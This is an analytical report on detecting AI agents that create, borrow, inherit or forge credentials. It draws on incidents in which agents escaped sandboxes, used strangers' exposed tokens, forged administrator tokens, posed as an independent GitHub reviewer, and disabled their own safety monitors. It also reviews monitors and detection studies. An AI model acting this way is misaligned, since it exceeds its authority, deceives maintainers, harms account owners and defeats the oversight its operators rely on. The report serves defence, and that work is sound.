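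An organisation can monitor new identities through its own account and token logs, because the server that creates an account also records it. Official American guidance may underrate these logs. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the monitoring practice lists the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not identities or API tokens. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters because an agent can create an administrator account with one ordinary-looking request to a server it is allowed to use.

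Network records are weak evidence of a new account. AISI, for example, discovered its agents' GitHub accounts only because of an alert about Tor traffic.

Operators can also easily monitor sign-ups by giving each agent an email address on a domain they control. Any verification message sent there alerts the operator to a sign-up, even with a service the operator has never heard of. If the mail server keeps a copy of each message, the agent can't delete the evidence. These alerts should rarely be false, but an empty inbox is weak evidence that the agent has opened no accounts, because it can register with a free email provider, as Mythos 5 did before it opened its PyPI account.

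The outside service has the fullest record of a sign-up, but it usually can't tell that an agent made it or which company was running the agent.

### A simple rule

A monitor first has to work out which run created the identity. This would be easy if every run had its own credential. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes ten design principles that NIST published on 27 October, under which each agent has a separate identity traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. For now, a monitor often has to identify the run by combining the time, the machine, the credential and the transcript.

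The rule below then compares the event with the declared list and scores whatever is not on it:

```
when a new identity e appears:

    runs = every run that could have created e,
           judging by time, machine, credential and transcript

    if runs is empty:
        page a responder and stop

    if runs contains one run, and e matches an unused entry
       on that run's declared list:
        log e and stop

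    lifetime  = 0 if e ends with the run
                1 if e ends within a day after the run
                2 if e lasts longer, or nobody knows

    privilege = 0 if e allows only reading
                1 if e allows writing or posting
                2 if e can manage users, keys or machines,
                  or nobody knows

    reach     = 0 if e works only inside the run's own environment
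                1 if e works on the internal network
                2 if e works on the public internet, or nobody knows

    score = lifetime + privilege + reach

    if score is 0 or 1:   log e
    if score is 2 or 3:   pause runs and ask the task's owner
    if score is 4 to 6:   pause runs and revoke e
```

The thresholds are invented, and an operator would have to adjust them to its own work. The score is a rough substitute for *L*, the loss that a pause would prevent, in the earlier calculation. It doesn't measure how likely the run is to be out of bounds.

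The rule gives sensible results for most of the identities described so far. The administrator accounts of 26 June score 5 (2 + 2 + 1), so the monitor would have revoked them. The one-year tokens of 9 July score 3 even if they allowed only reading. A quick tunnel to a harmless web page scores 2, but the score rises to 4 if the agent adds a start-up entry that keeps the tunnel running indefinitely. The monitor should therefore recalculate the score when an identity's circumstances change.

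Counting public reach greatly raises the score of the account that posed as an independent reviewer on GitHub. The account has no special permissions, but it scores 5 because it is permanent, can post and is open to the whole internet.

The rule is too strict in at least one common situation. Installing a database inside a disposable container often creates an administrator account for that database, which scores 2 and pauses the run. Operators could avoid this by declaring in advance that agents may create anything that exists only inside the container. When runs share credentials, the monitor may be unable to identify which of 50 runs created an account, and it then has to pause all 50. Giving each run its own credential lets the monitor pause only the run responsible.

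### An invented run

Suppose an operator asks an agent to repair the login page of a web shop. The run starts at 09:00 and should end by 11:00. The owner has declared one ordinary account, login-test, which is on the internal test server and expires at 11:00.

| Time | Event | Source | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | The agent creates login-test | Test server's user log | Declared | Log |
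| 09:30 | A build tool issues a read-only internal token that lasts an hour | Token server's log | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | Log |
| 09:47 | The agent opens a quick tunnel to show the repaired page | Process record | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | Pause and ask the owner |
| 09:58 | The owner approves the tunnel until 11:00 | Owner's reply | Declared | Resume |
| 10:21 | The agent creates a permanent administrator, login-fix, on the test server | Test server's user log | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | Pause and disable the account |

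The 11-minute pause at 09:47 turned out to be unnecessary. An operator who finds that owners approve nearly every tunnel could declare tunnels in advance for this kind of task, with a time limit.

The event at 10:21 is harder to attribute because three runs share a credential for the test server, and the server's log shows only that credential. The monitor finds the command that created the account, login-fix, in only one of the three transcripts, so it pauses only that run. The monitor disables the account at 10:22, but between 10:21 and 10:22 a second run finds the password in a shared folder, logs in as login-fix and issues itself a token valid for 30 days.

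### Stopping, revoking and searching

Pausing the first run does not stop the second, and disabling login-fix may not cancel the 30-day token. Responders therefore have three jobs:

1. **Stop the run** and save its transcript and environment for investigators.
2. **Revoke everything the run created.** For each identity, responders also need to check whether it created others, and continue until they find no more.
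3. **Search other runs for the same names.** These include account names, device names, email addresses and tunnel addresses. For tokens, a fingerprint computed from the token is safer to search for than the token itself, because the search doesn't then spread a working credential.

In the example, a search for "login-fix" would lead responders to the second run and its token. The monitor should also have reported the token when the second run created it, but only if the server that issued it sends its logs to the monitor.

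OpenAI says that in the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed the 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and terminated six *pods* (groups of running containers) that models had created. The accounts were only about one in 15 of these items. Responders can use an alert on new accounts to decide where to start, but it is a poor guide to how much they will find.

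A search can also turn up credentials for other companies. OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among files saved from the outside storage account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Operators do not always make contact this quickly. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia of another breach 84 days after it happened.

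The October guidance covers much of the same work. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian news report, says the guidance tells responders to isolate affected systems, revoke credentials and find the root cause instead of only fixing the flaw that the agents used. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, and should confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown controls work before restarting any agents.

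The guidance's definitions are less useful for deciding when to raise an alarm. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed. An account created this way is just as dangerous as one the agent creates uninstructed, and responders may need days to trace the instructions to their source. The monitor should therefore raise the same alarm in both cases.

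### Agents that nobody has registered

The rule depends on the operator knowing which agents are running. But employees install agents without telling their IT department, and these agents have no run record or declared list. A defender who finds a new tunnel on an employee's laptop may first have to determine whether an agent was running there.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well software can find such agents on Windows computers. Its open-source program, Agent Detector, is designed to scan a machine every hour. The program looks for known AI tools, connections to AI services, configuration files and traces of past use. Its catalogue contains 39 tools and 184 entries for the addresses of AI services. It doesn't read prompts or file contents, and doesn't block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows a notice that the user must acknowledge.

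The test used 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a real AI service open and repeatedly ran a harmless command. They used invalid keys, so no model answered. Canale and Soulis also ran nine harmless workloads. Three of these were *behavioural twins*, copies of an agent's script that contacted an ordinary service, such as a software registry, instead of an AI model. The twins started the same programs and connected in the same pattern.

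They compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods and repeated the whole test five times on one laptop. The table gives the majority result for each workload:

| Method | Agents detected (of 12) | Agents missed | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Twins flagged (of 3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known program names | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection that also runs a command shell | 9 | 25% | 4 | 3 |
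| Any program with a web connection that also runs a command shell | 10 | 17% | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both behavioural methods flagged all three twins. The fourth false alarm was `npm install`, an everyday command that downloads JavaScript packages and may run their installation scripts.

Canale and Soulis argue that these errors are unavoidable for any method that uses only behaviour. They describe a running program by its behaviour and by the names attached to it, such as the name of the software or of the service it contacts. They call these names "identity", which is a different sense from the one used in this report. If an agent and a harmless program behave identically, a detector that looks only at behaviour must give the same result for both, so it will either miss the agent or flag the harmless program.

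The name of the AI service a program contacts isn't enough to identify an agent, because a simple chat program may contact the same service. Only the agent goes on to run commands, so Agent Detector's main rule for unknown agents looks for a program that both contacts an AI service and runs a command shell.

The argument is valid but applies to few cases, because real agents and ordinary scripts rarely behave identically. A better behavioural method might detect that a program runs a command each time a model finishes replying. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this possibility and leave it for future work.

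Agent Detector's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. Canale and Soulis corrected the program after earlier rounds of the same test had exposed its mistakes, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. The program detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five rounds. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. Zero false alarms in nine is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 34%, by the exact method Canale and Soulis use for their confidence intervals.

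Agent Detector has a serious weakness in that its results depend on when it scans. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the program identifies the services from Windows' temporary record of recent DNS lookups. That record lasted at most one to five minutes, while the agent's connection stayed open, so a later scan could fail to identify the service. In a separate test, 40 scans at random moments detected an agent that worked in short bursts only 15 times. The program also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown relay.

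More frequent scans would help and seem practical. A scan used about 0.4 seconds of processor time, so scanning every minute would use less than ten minutes a day. Continuous recording might be better. Canale and Soulis mention Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that can log each new program, network connection and DNS query as it happens, but they did not test it.

None of the workloads created an account or published a tunnel, so the study doesn't measure how well anything detects new identities. It does suggest that detection is difficult because a developer and an agent can open a tunnel with the same program and command, and the process record may look identical. To tell them apart, a defender needs to know what started the program and whether anybody approved it.

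### Google's agent detectors

Google sells monitoring for agents that customers run on its own cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists about 50 detectors, all still in preview in a copy from May 2026. Five of them concern tokens:

| What triggers the detector | How this report would classify it |
|---|---|
| An agent's service account signs a request to get an access token for another service account | Created token |
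| An agent misuses delegated permissions to get tokens from a more privileged service account | Created token with higher privilege |
| An agent gets an access token across project boundaries | Created token with wider reach |
| An agent gets an OpenID token, which proves who an account is, across project boundaries | Created token with wider reach |
| An agent fetches a service account's token from the platform's metadata server | Usually an issued token |

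No detector on the list is for new user accounts, service accounts or long-lived keys, and none specifically covers DNS records or tunnels. Some might catch a related step, such as a program starting with a forbidden proxy setting. Google also has threat detectors that aren't specific to agents, which may alert customers to new keys.

Google gives all five token detectors low severity by default. That is reasonable for the metadata server, since programs in Google's cloud routinely get their credentials there. It seems too low for getting a token from a more privileged account, which is similar to how OpenAI's agents became administrators in June. Google rates repeated attempts that end in "permission denied" as medium severity. A customer who reads only medium and high alerts could therefore see that an agent kept failing to get access but miss one that succeeded.

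The four detectors for newly generated tokens rely on logs of access to Google's identity system, so customers should check that those logs are switched on. The detectors that watch programs inside the agent's environment can take up to a minute to start, and an agent could open a tunnel in that time.

### OpenAI's monitoring since July

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. In August, OpenAI announced a common monitoring baseline for its research systems, covering identity and access management, networks and the *control plane* (the systems that create and configure machines). It is also adding sensors on individual machines, tripwires and automated tests of its controls. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password that no task requires, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

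The baseline should make new accounts easier to find, but it may not cover all of them. OpenAI has not said whether the baseline includes user lists kept by individual servers, such as the one that held the accounts of 26 June.

OpenAI has also expanded its use of AI models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as OpenAI presented it on 29 October. Simple classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events. For sensitive work, according to OpenAI, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs, which could expose an agent whose transcript doesn't match what its machine did.

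For its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents, OpenAI skips the classifiers and sends everything to the reviewing model. This model checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. After a check, it aims to notify staff of any alert within 30 minutes, and they have another 30 minutes to review it.

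If each stage took the full time, 90 minutes could pass between the creation of an account and a pause. On 26 June, the pause would have come at 21:58, about an hour before agents downloaded their first plug-in to the package server. An automatic rule for new identities could respond much faster because it needs only a log entry and a declared list.

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have paged its security team about the July agents more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

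This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and OpenAI has published no independent validation. OpenAI also built the expanded system after studying the incident, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about the same kind of test and let the run continue.

It is also unclear which escape OpenAI counted. Thirty hours before the first known leak of Hugging Face's internal data is 22:38 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July, almost two days earlier. The replay may start from 9 July, when two agents gained full control inside the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox and one of them then reached the internet through the package server. If so, it doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier internet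 access.

A real case from September is better evidence because nobody selected the event in advance. During a training run, a model used a DNS misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This information also comes from OpenAI. The case involved internet access, so it doesn't show how reliably the monitors would notice a new account.

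Monitoring can also be incomplete. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during two coding jobs and launched some other software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

No one seems to have published an independent test of OpenAI's deployed system. The closest work is METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which presents preliminary results from a prototype test of how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks. Opening an account that nobody requested could be one such task. However, METR published it in January, before OpenAI expanded its system, and was testing monitoring in general.

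Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* argues this about GPT-6 Astra and suggests that OpenAI is playing down the change. It quotes OpenAI's safety document, which describes the model's alignment as the main way to avoid harm in large-scale public use and says there is "no substitute" for it.

A fairly simple way for an outside evaluator to test the monitors would be to have agents create accounts, tokens and tunnels in some runs, mix these with ordinary runs, and count the misses and false alarms, without telling OpenAI in advance which runs were which. Replaying one incident can't provide a miss rate or a false alarm rate, and an operator needs both to judge how far to trust an alarm.

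## Borrowed, inherited and forged credentials

A monitor for new identities raises no alert when an agent logs in with an existing credential. It can also miss a forged token, because the server that accepts the token never issued it. To catch these cases, defenders have to watch how credentials are used as well as when they are created.

### Borrowed tokens

OpenAI's agents were using strangers' tokens almost two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 13 May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file. After web searches for the file's name and contents failed, the agent guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face and used a user's publicly exposed token to look for it there. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and host their relays. At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, another agent found 14 more.

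The agents also used someone else's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found the login details in a public archive of pasted text at 18:14 on 9 July and made their first confirmed upload 45 minutes later. The account already existed, so neither the service nor OpenAI had a new account to detect.

The service that issued a token can still detect its use from a new address. This signal is fairly weak on Hugging Face, where many users run programs on rented cloud machines and their addresses change all the time. Relays weaken it further. In July, agents used one Hugging Face token through a public screenshot service, so the request would have seemed to come from the screenshot service's operator.

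The agent's operator has a better test, because it knows which credentials it gave to each run. It can compare every credential in an outgoing request with the run's declared list and flag any that are not on it. OpenAI's web-fetching service, WebCache, kept records detailed enough to show that two requests on 26 May used the same person's token. The agent of 13 May also had internet access through WebCache, so this rule could probably have raised an alarm 58 days before agents found the 14 tokens.

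The rule works only where the operator can read the request before encryption, such as in WebCache or the agent's own commands. It might have missed some of the July traffic, which left through the package server and a chain of outside services. It would also cause false alarms when a task legitimately includes somebody's token, unless the owner remembers to declare it.

Hugging Face could have cancelled the 14 tokens without detecting any agent, because they were in a public dataset on its own platform, where it could search for tokens it had issued. The tokens' owners could also have helped, because they know which repositories they created. When it announced the intrusion, Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity, but few people do this without being asked.

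### Accounts and tokens left by earlier runs

An agent inherits a credential when it takes over one that another run left behind. In AISI's July tests, a Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its own GitHub login details so that other agents on the same challenge could use them, according to iTnews. It later added instructions for coordinating. AISI confirms that later agents found and used accounts left in this way.

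According to Noqta (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that registered with DNS and tunnel providers also inherited a GitHub token that another agent had left exposed. That other agent was presumably running on Mythos 5, the only other model that went out of bounds in AISI's tests. If so, the token passed between models from competing developers, and neither developer could have followed it by monitoring only its own model.

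If AISI had been alerted when the first agent opened its account, it could have closed the account before later runs inherited it. Those runs created nothing new that could have triggered another alert. GitHub was also badly placed to notice the change of user, because all the runs came from AISI's research environment. GitHub may have seen only one account in use from one organisation's network, as it would with an ordinary account.

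AISI could have noticed this because it had the transcripts of every run. An operator that records which run created each account can raise an alarm when any other run uses that account. This takes only a text search for the account's name and a fingerprint of its token. When operators want agents to share an account, they can put that on the declared list.

Old transcripts are worth searching too. iTnews reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 of them, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it may have missed. The operator also needs help from outside services to deal with accounts that agents opened there. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created to deceive the maintainer and worked with AISI to remove what was left.

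Some inherited material has no account name to search for. On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found the signing key in a part of the package server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had also left the material needed to decrypt the key, along with code for making tokens with it. According to OpenAI, the new agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server because they could make another administrator token at any time.

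### Tokens that no server issued

Many systems use *signed* tokens. A signed token contains an account name, a set of permissions, an expiry date and a signature that the issuing server calculates with a secret key. If the signature is valid, the receiving server accepts the token's contents, usually without checking with the issuer that it made the token. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make tokens that pass the check, with any account name and permissions they choose.

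OpenAI's agents forged tokens for systems at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. On 12 July, they used signing material from Hugging Face to forge a token for its internal storage service and downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The next morning, they stole the signing key of OpenAI's package server and forged an administrator token. Within half an hour, they had used it to list the server's users, groups, permissions and licences.

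The agents obtained the administrator token of 26 June by submitting a forged token with an invalid signature, which the server mistakenly replaced with a genuine one. Because the server signed the replacement, it could have recorded issuing it. The server had no part in making the token of 13 July, so even a perfect log of issued tokens would not have included it.

A defender can detect this kind of forgery by looking for tokens that were used but have no record of being issued. The issuing server has to log each token's serial number, account, permissions and expiry date, and every service that accepts tokens has to log the same details at each use. A token that appears only in the services' logs is either forged or missing from the issuing server's log because of a logging fault. The comparison should cover all four details, since a forged token could carry the serial number of a genuine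 one.

This comparison should produce few false alarms, but many services log far less than it requires. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has said whether it could have made such a comparison in July.

Cancelling a forged token does little good while the thief still has the key. The owner must replace it, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old key and may interrupt work across the company. OpenAI did not know about the 13 July theft, so the stolen key still worked six days later when the other model's agents found it.

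### Threats spread over several sessions

When one run leaves a credential and another picks it up, a monitor that reads each run separately captures only part of what happened. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) tests how well AI models detect attacks divided in this way across *sessions*, which are separate conversations with an agent, similar to runs.

Each scenario in the benchmark gives an agent a job, such as customer support or code review, and rules about what it must not do. An attacker then spreads a forbidden request over several sessions. For example, the attacker might first ask which data sources are available, then ask for a summary of a configuration file in another session, and later ask the agent to send that summary to an outside address. Each request could pass as normal work. An attack scenario averages about 26 messages, about four of which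 belong to the attack.

The 54 scenarios include 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless cases, and 14 harmless cases designed to look suspicious, such as a long series of approvals. Azarafrooz also made a harder version of the attacks by having Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite any session that a detector had flagged when given that session alone. The model had up to six attempts to make each session pass, and had to keep concrete details such as web addresses and file paths. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

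Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session alone and flagged the scenario if any session broke the rules. Another read the full log in order. The third read up to 50 entries that a separate program had ranked as the most unusual.

| What the detector read | Original attacks found (of 26) | Rewritten attacks found (of 26) | Ordinary harmless cases flagged (of 14) | Suspicious-looking harmless cases flagged (of 14) |
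|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Up to 50 unusual entries | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model was no better at finding attacks when it read the full log than when it read single sessions, although it raised fewer false alarms. The logs fit easily within the text it could take in at once, filling at most 15% of it. According to Azarafrooz, the full log didn't help because the harmless messages made the few that mattered hard to spot.

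After the rewriting, the full-log detector found five of the 12 attacks that the single-session detector missed, and the single-session detector found six that the full-log detector missed. Together they found 19, as many as the detector that read only unusual entries, but using both would also produce the false alarms of both.

Five of the attacks only became visible in the full log. In one of them, the attacker gathered credentials step by step, and in another, the attacker changed identity between sessions. The detector with 50 entries missed the change of identity because, after the rewriting, the messages that revealed it no longer ranked as unusual enough to keep. A selection method can therefore discard the evidence that a defender needs for attribution.

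These results show broad patterns at best. With only 26 attacks, finding 19 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 54% to 86%, and finding 13 with a rate of about 32% to 68%. The scenarios are synthetic, every model came from Anthropic, and Azarafrooz did not try to improve the prompts. The rewriting targeted the single-session detector, so that detector's fall from 26 attacks found to 14 is partly a result of the design. The paper gives both 12 and 14 as the number of attacks the rewriting disguised completely, but only 12 fits the detection results.

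The benchmark also has people attacking through an agent, and its detectors read the messages those people sent. It doesn't cover agents that log in with each other's accounts. That problem is easier in one respect, because an inherited account has the same name in both runs, and an exact-match search will find it however many harmless messages surround it. Azarafrooz did not test exact searches, but it would make sense to run them first and keep AI detectors for runs that seem to share a plan without sharing a credential.

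### How the two companies connected their cases

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the agents were running on. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. The agents were in fact running on an unreleased model that its developer was testing, a possibility Hugging Face didn't mention.

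On 20 July, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had found in the Organization 1 account, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

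The credentials alone would not have proved the connection, because several thieves can steal the same credential. OpenAI says only that this match meant the companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account added limited evidence, because OpenAI had found the credentials there, so both matches came from the same set of files. An unrelated attacker could also have used the account, since its login details were public.

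The server name was probably the strongest evidence. It pointed to a particular machine at OpenAI, and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it. But Hugging Face may not have understood the name until OpenAI called. Hugging Face has not said when it found the name or whether it knew whose server it was.

### What names and accounts can prove

Most of the accounts in this case belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. The Organization 1 account belonged to one of that service's users, the 14 tokens to Hugging Face users, and the sandbox the agents used as their base to another company's customer. An investigator who treated each account's owner as a suspect would mostly have been investigating victims. A forged token can be even more misleading, because the forger chooses the account name in it.

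Names that agents choose for themselves are also easy to misread. Two important agents on the July message board had names beginning with PHASEONE, because the second had the same task as the first. METR's investigators at first thought the word referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The package server couldn't be used to settle such questions, because it wasn't designed to keep different users' activity separate.

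An account name is better evidence of which run acted when the operator gives every run its own credential. It is still unreliable if the agent shares that credential, as agents did repeatedly in July.

Attribution also has several levels. When the two companies connected their cases on 20 July, they established only which organisation was responsible. OpenAI still had to find out which models and runs were involved. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, but OpenAI then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

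### Records that two organisations can match

An attacked organisation sees requests arrive, and an agent's operator sees them leave. To match their cases, the two need records that have something in common:

| Record | At the attacked organisation | At the agent's operator | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential fingerprints | Stolen credentials and when staff cancelled them | Credentials in agents' files, messages and requests | The same theft, unless several thieves had the credential |
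| Outside accounts and relays | Accounts and addresses that sent or stored data | Accounts and addresses that runs contacted | Shared infrastructure |
| Server and device names | Names in logs and recovered files | A list of the operator's own machines | A particular organisation |
| File fingerprints | Files the intruder left | Files that runs created or uploaded | The same tools |
| Times in UTC | When each request arrived | When each request left and which run sent it | A particular run |

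Two organisations can compare fingerprints of tokens and files only if they calculate them by the same method. Fingerprints of long random tokens are safe to exchange, but somebody could recover a short password from its fingerprint by calculating the fingerprints of likely guesses and comparing them.

Investigators need times to identify a run, but times alone are unreliable. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian-links, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which relies on the agents' logs from a code sandbox and begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the agents' first success in running code in that sandbox to 08:30, about six hours later. The logs may include earlier requests to the sandbox, or one company may have missed something. The two companies also disagree by almost a day about when the sandbox joined Hugging Face's private network.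 Investigators with only these times might have concluded that they were looking at different events.

The operator's outgoing records are especially important when an agent uses relays. If the agent sends a request through the package server and then an outside service, the attacked organisation sees only the last address. Somebody has to record each step, and only the operator can connect the first one to a run.

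Organisations can collect most of these details quickly. Hugging Face used AI models to find signs of the intrusion in its log and list the credentials involved, which it says took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

The two companies could perhaps have connected their cases on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Hugging Face's announcement contained no account names, server names or fingerprints for other companies to search for. Publishing the storage account's name could have warned the attacker and cast suspicion on the account's owner, but Hugging Face could have shared it privately with customers who asked. If OpenAI had then searched the records of its package server, which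 had fetched files from that account, it would probably have found the name two days before agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store.

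## What account checks can and cannot establish about a fabricated identity

A service can compare records with an agent's operator after an incident, but at sign-up it has to decide using only what the applicant provides, often within seconds. In AISI's July test, GitHub accepted both the account that proposed malicious code and the account that posed as an independent reviewer. This could have happened even if GitHub's checks worked as intended, because most sign-up checks test whether an applicant controls something, such as an inbox, and someone using an invented name can control an inbox.

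### What each check proves

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, review the checks that online services commonly use and how people get around them:

| Check | What passing it proves | How to pass it under an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email | The applicant could read that inbox at that moment | Open another inbox |
| Text message | The applicant could receive messages at that number | Get a virtual phone number |
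| Payment card | The applicant had card details that the issuer accepted | Use a virtual card |
| Photo of a document, often with a selfie | The applicant had images that appeared to match | Generate the images, or buy photos of a real person holding a passport |
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved the puzzle | Have an AI model solve it, or pay a person a fraction of a cent |

One person can have many inboxes and several phone numbers, so none of these checks shows that two accounts belong to two people. A document check comes closest, but remote versions depend on pictures. In the United States, services can pay the motor vehicle administrators' association to check driving licences. This catches some fakes, but according to Adler and colleagues, it did not compare the picture with the official photograph.

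Even a flawless document check would show only that a real person took part in the sign-up. That person could hand the account to an agent the next day, and the service's records would still show the person's name. The checks therefore don't establish who directs an account, and they become weaker evidence of it as time passes.

Account checks can still make deception harder. When Mythos 5 was trying to open a PyPI account, one email provider's demand for a phone number delayed it until it found another provider that let it register. A service that checks only for a working inbox therefore relies on the checks of the least demanding email provider it accepts.

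An applicant can skip the checks by buying an account that somebody else registered. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year for this underground market as of 2022. The range is too wide to indicate much about the scale of the problem, but the existence of a market shows that accounts are for sale.

### Why several accounts defeat a count

Suppose 60 members of an online community vote on a proposal, with 20 in favour and 40 against. One supporter who opens 21 extra accounts can win the vote by 41 to 40. If the community requires a two-thirds majority, the supporter needs 60 extra accounts. The stricter rule makes cheating take more work, but also makes it harder for honest supporters to win.

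In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many identities to gain influence. John Douceur gave the classic account in a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with each other directly. He argued that such attacks are almost always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

The GitHub maintainer was not counting votes, but a favourable review is useful evidence only if the reviewer is independent. Suppose that an independent reviewer approves 90% of harmless code and 10% of malicious code. One approval is then nine times as likely if the code is harmless. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the code's author controls all the reviewers, who will then approve anything. The table shows how many times likelier unanimous approval is for harmless code than for malicious code, using these invented rates:

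| Number of approvals | Reviewers certainly independent | 20% chance that the author controls them all |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 729 | 3.9 |

In the last column, further approvals barely help. Malicious code has at least a 20% chance of unanimous approval, so the ratio cannot exceed 5, however many strangers approve. A maintainer would learn more from one reviewer known to be independent. The calculation also overstates the evidence from strangers' approvals, because it assumes that people who submit harmless code are just as likely to invent reviewers as people who submit malicious code.

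### Can a service recognise an agent by its traces?

A service might try to identify agents by how they behave. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether outsiders could use open sources, meaning information anyone can collect without special access, to detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners, including security engineers, investigators and AI safety researchers.

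The interviewees disagreed about whether technical traces can distinguish agents from people. A software engineer who had built AI products thought it would be "futile to try and determine the differences", because agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and connections as people. The engineer recommended using the same security methods against agents as against human attackers.

Others thought some anomalies could help detect agents, such as working around the clock or publishing several posts within a millisecond. A machine learning engineer suggested that agents might also have recognisable habits, such as favouring certain domain names or cloud providers, or putting emojis in system messages where they don't belong.

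Timing seems to be the weakest of these signals. Three experts interviewed for another part of the study doubted it. An agent could pause overnight or randomise its delays, and one expert pointed out that a long task done step by step might look human even without disguise. Bollinger and colleagues rate the detection value of continuous activity as low.

The GitHub case supports doubts about using the timing of an account's activity to detect a fabricated identity. The contributor account could have been active through the night, but so could a person working to a deadline or in a different time zone. The agent also planned to space out its two accounts' comments, and the reviewer account probably posted too little to reveal any daily pattern.

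The same three experts had more confidence in checking what an agent produces. They suggested looking for work that is far more thorough than the task requires, or for great sophistication applied to a trivial goal. Inventing several correspondents to retrieve a flag in a hacking exercise would fit the second description well. But GitHub could not compare the effort with the goal, because it did not know about the exercise and saw what looked like an ordinary bug fix.

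GitHub would also have missed traffic to the companies that run advanced AI models, which one interviewee called the most reliable signal available. An agent's machine contacts the model provider over a separate connection that GitHub can't see. AISI could have seen both connections, but every run in its test needed a model, so this traffic would not have distinguished the bad runs from the others.

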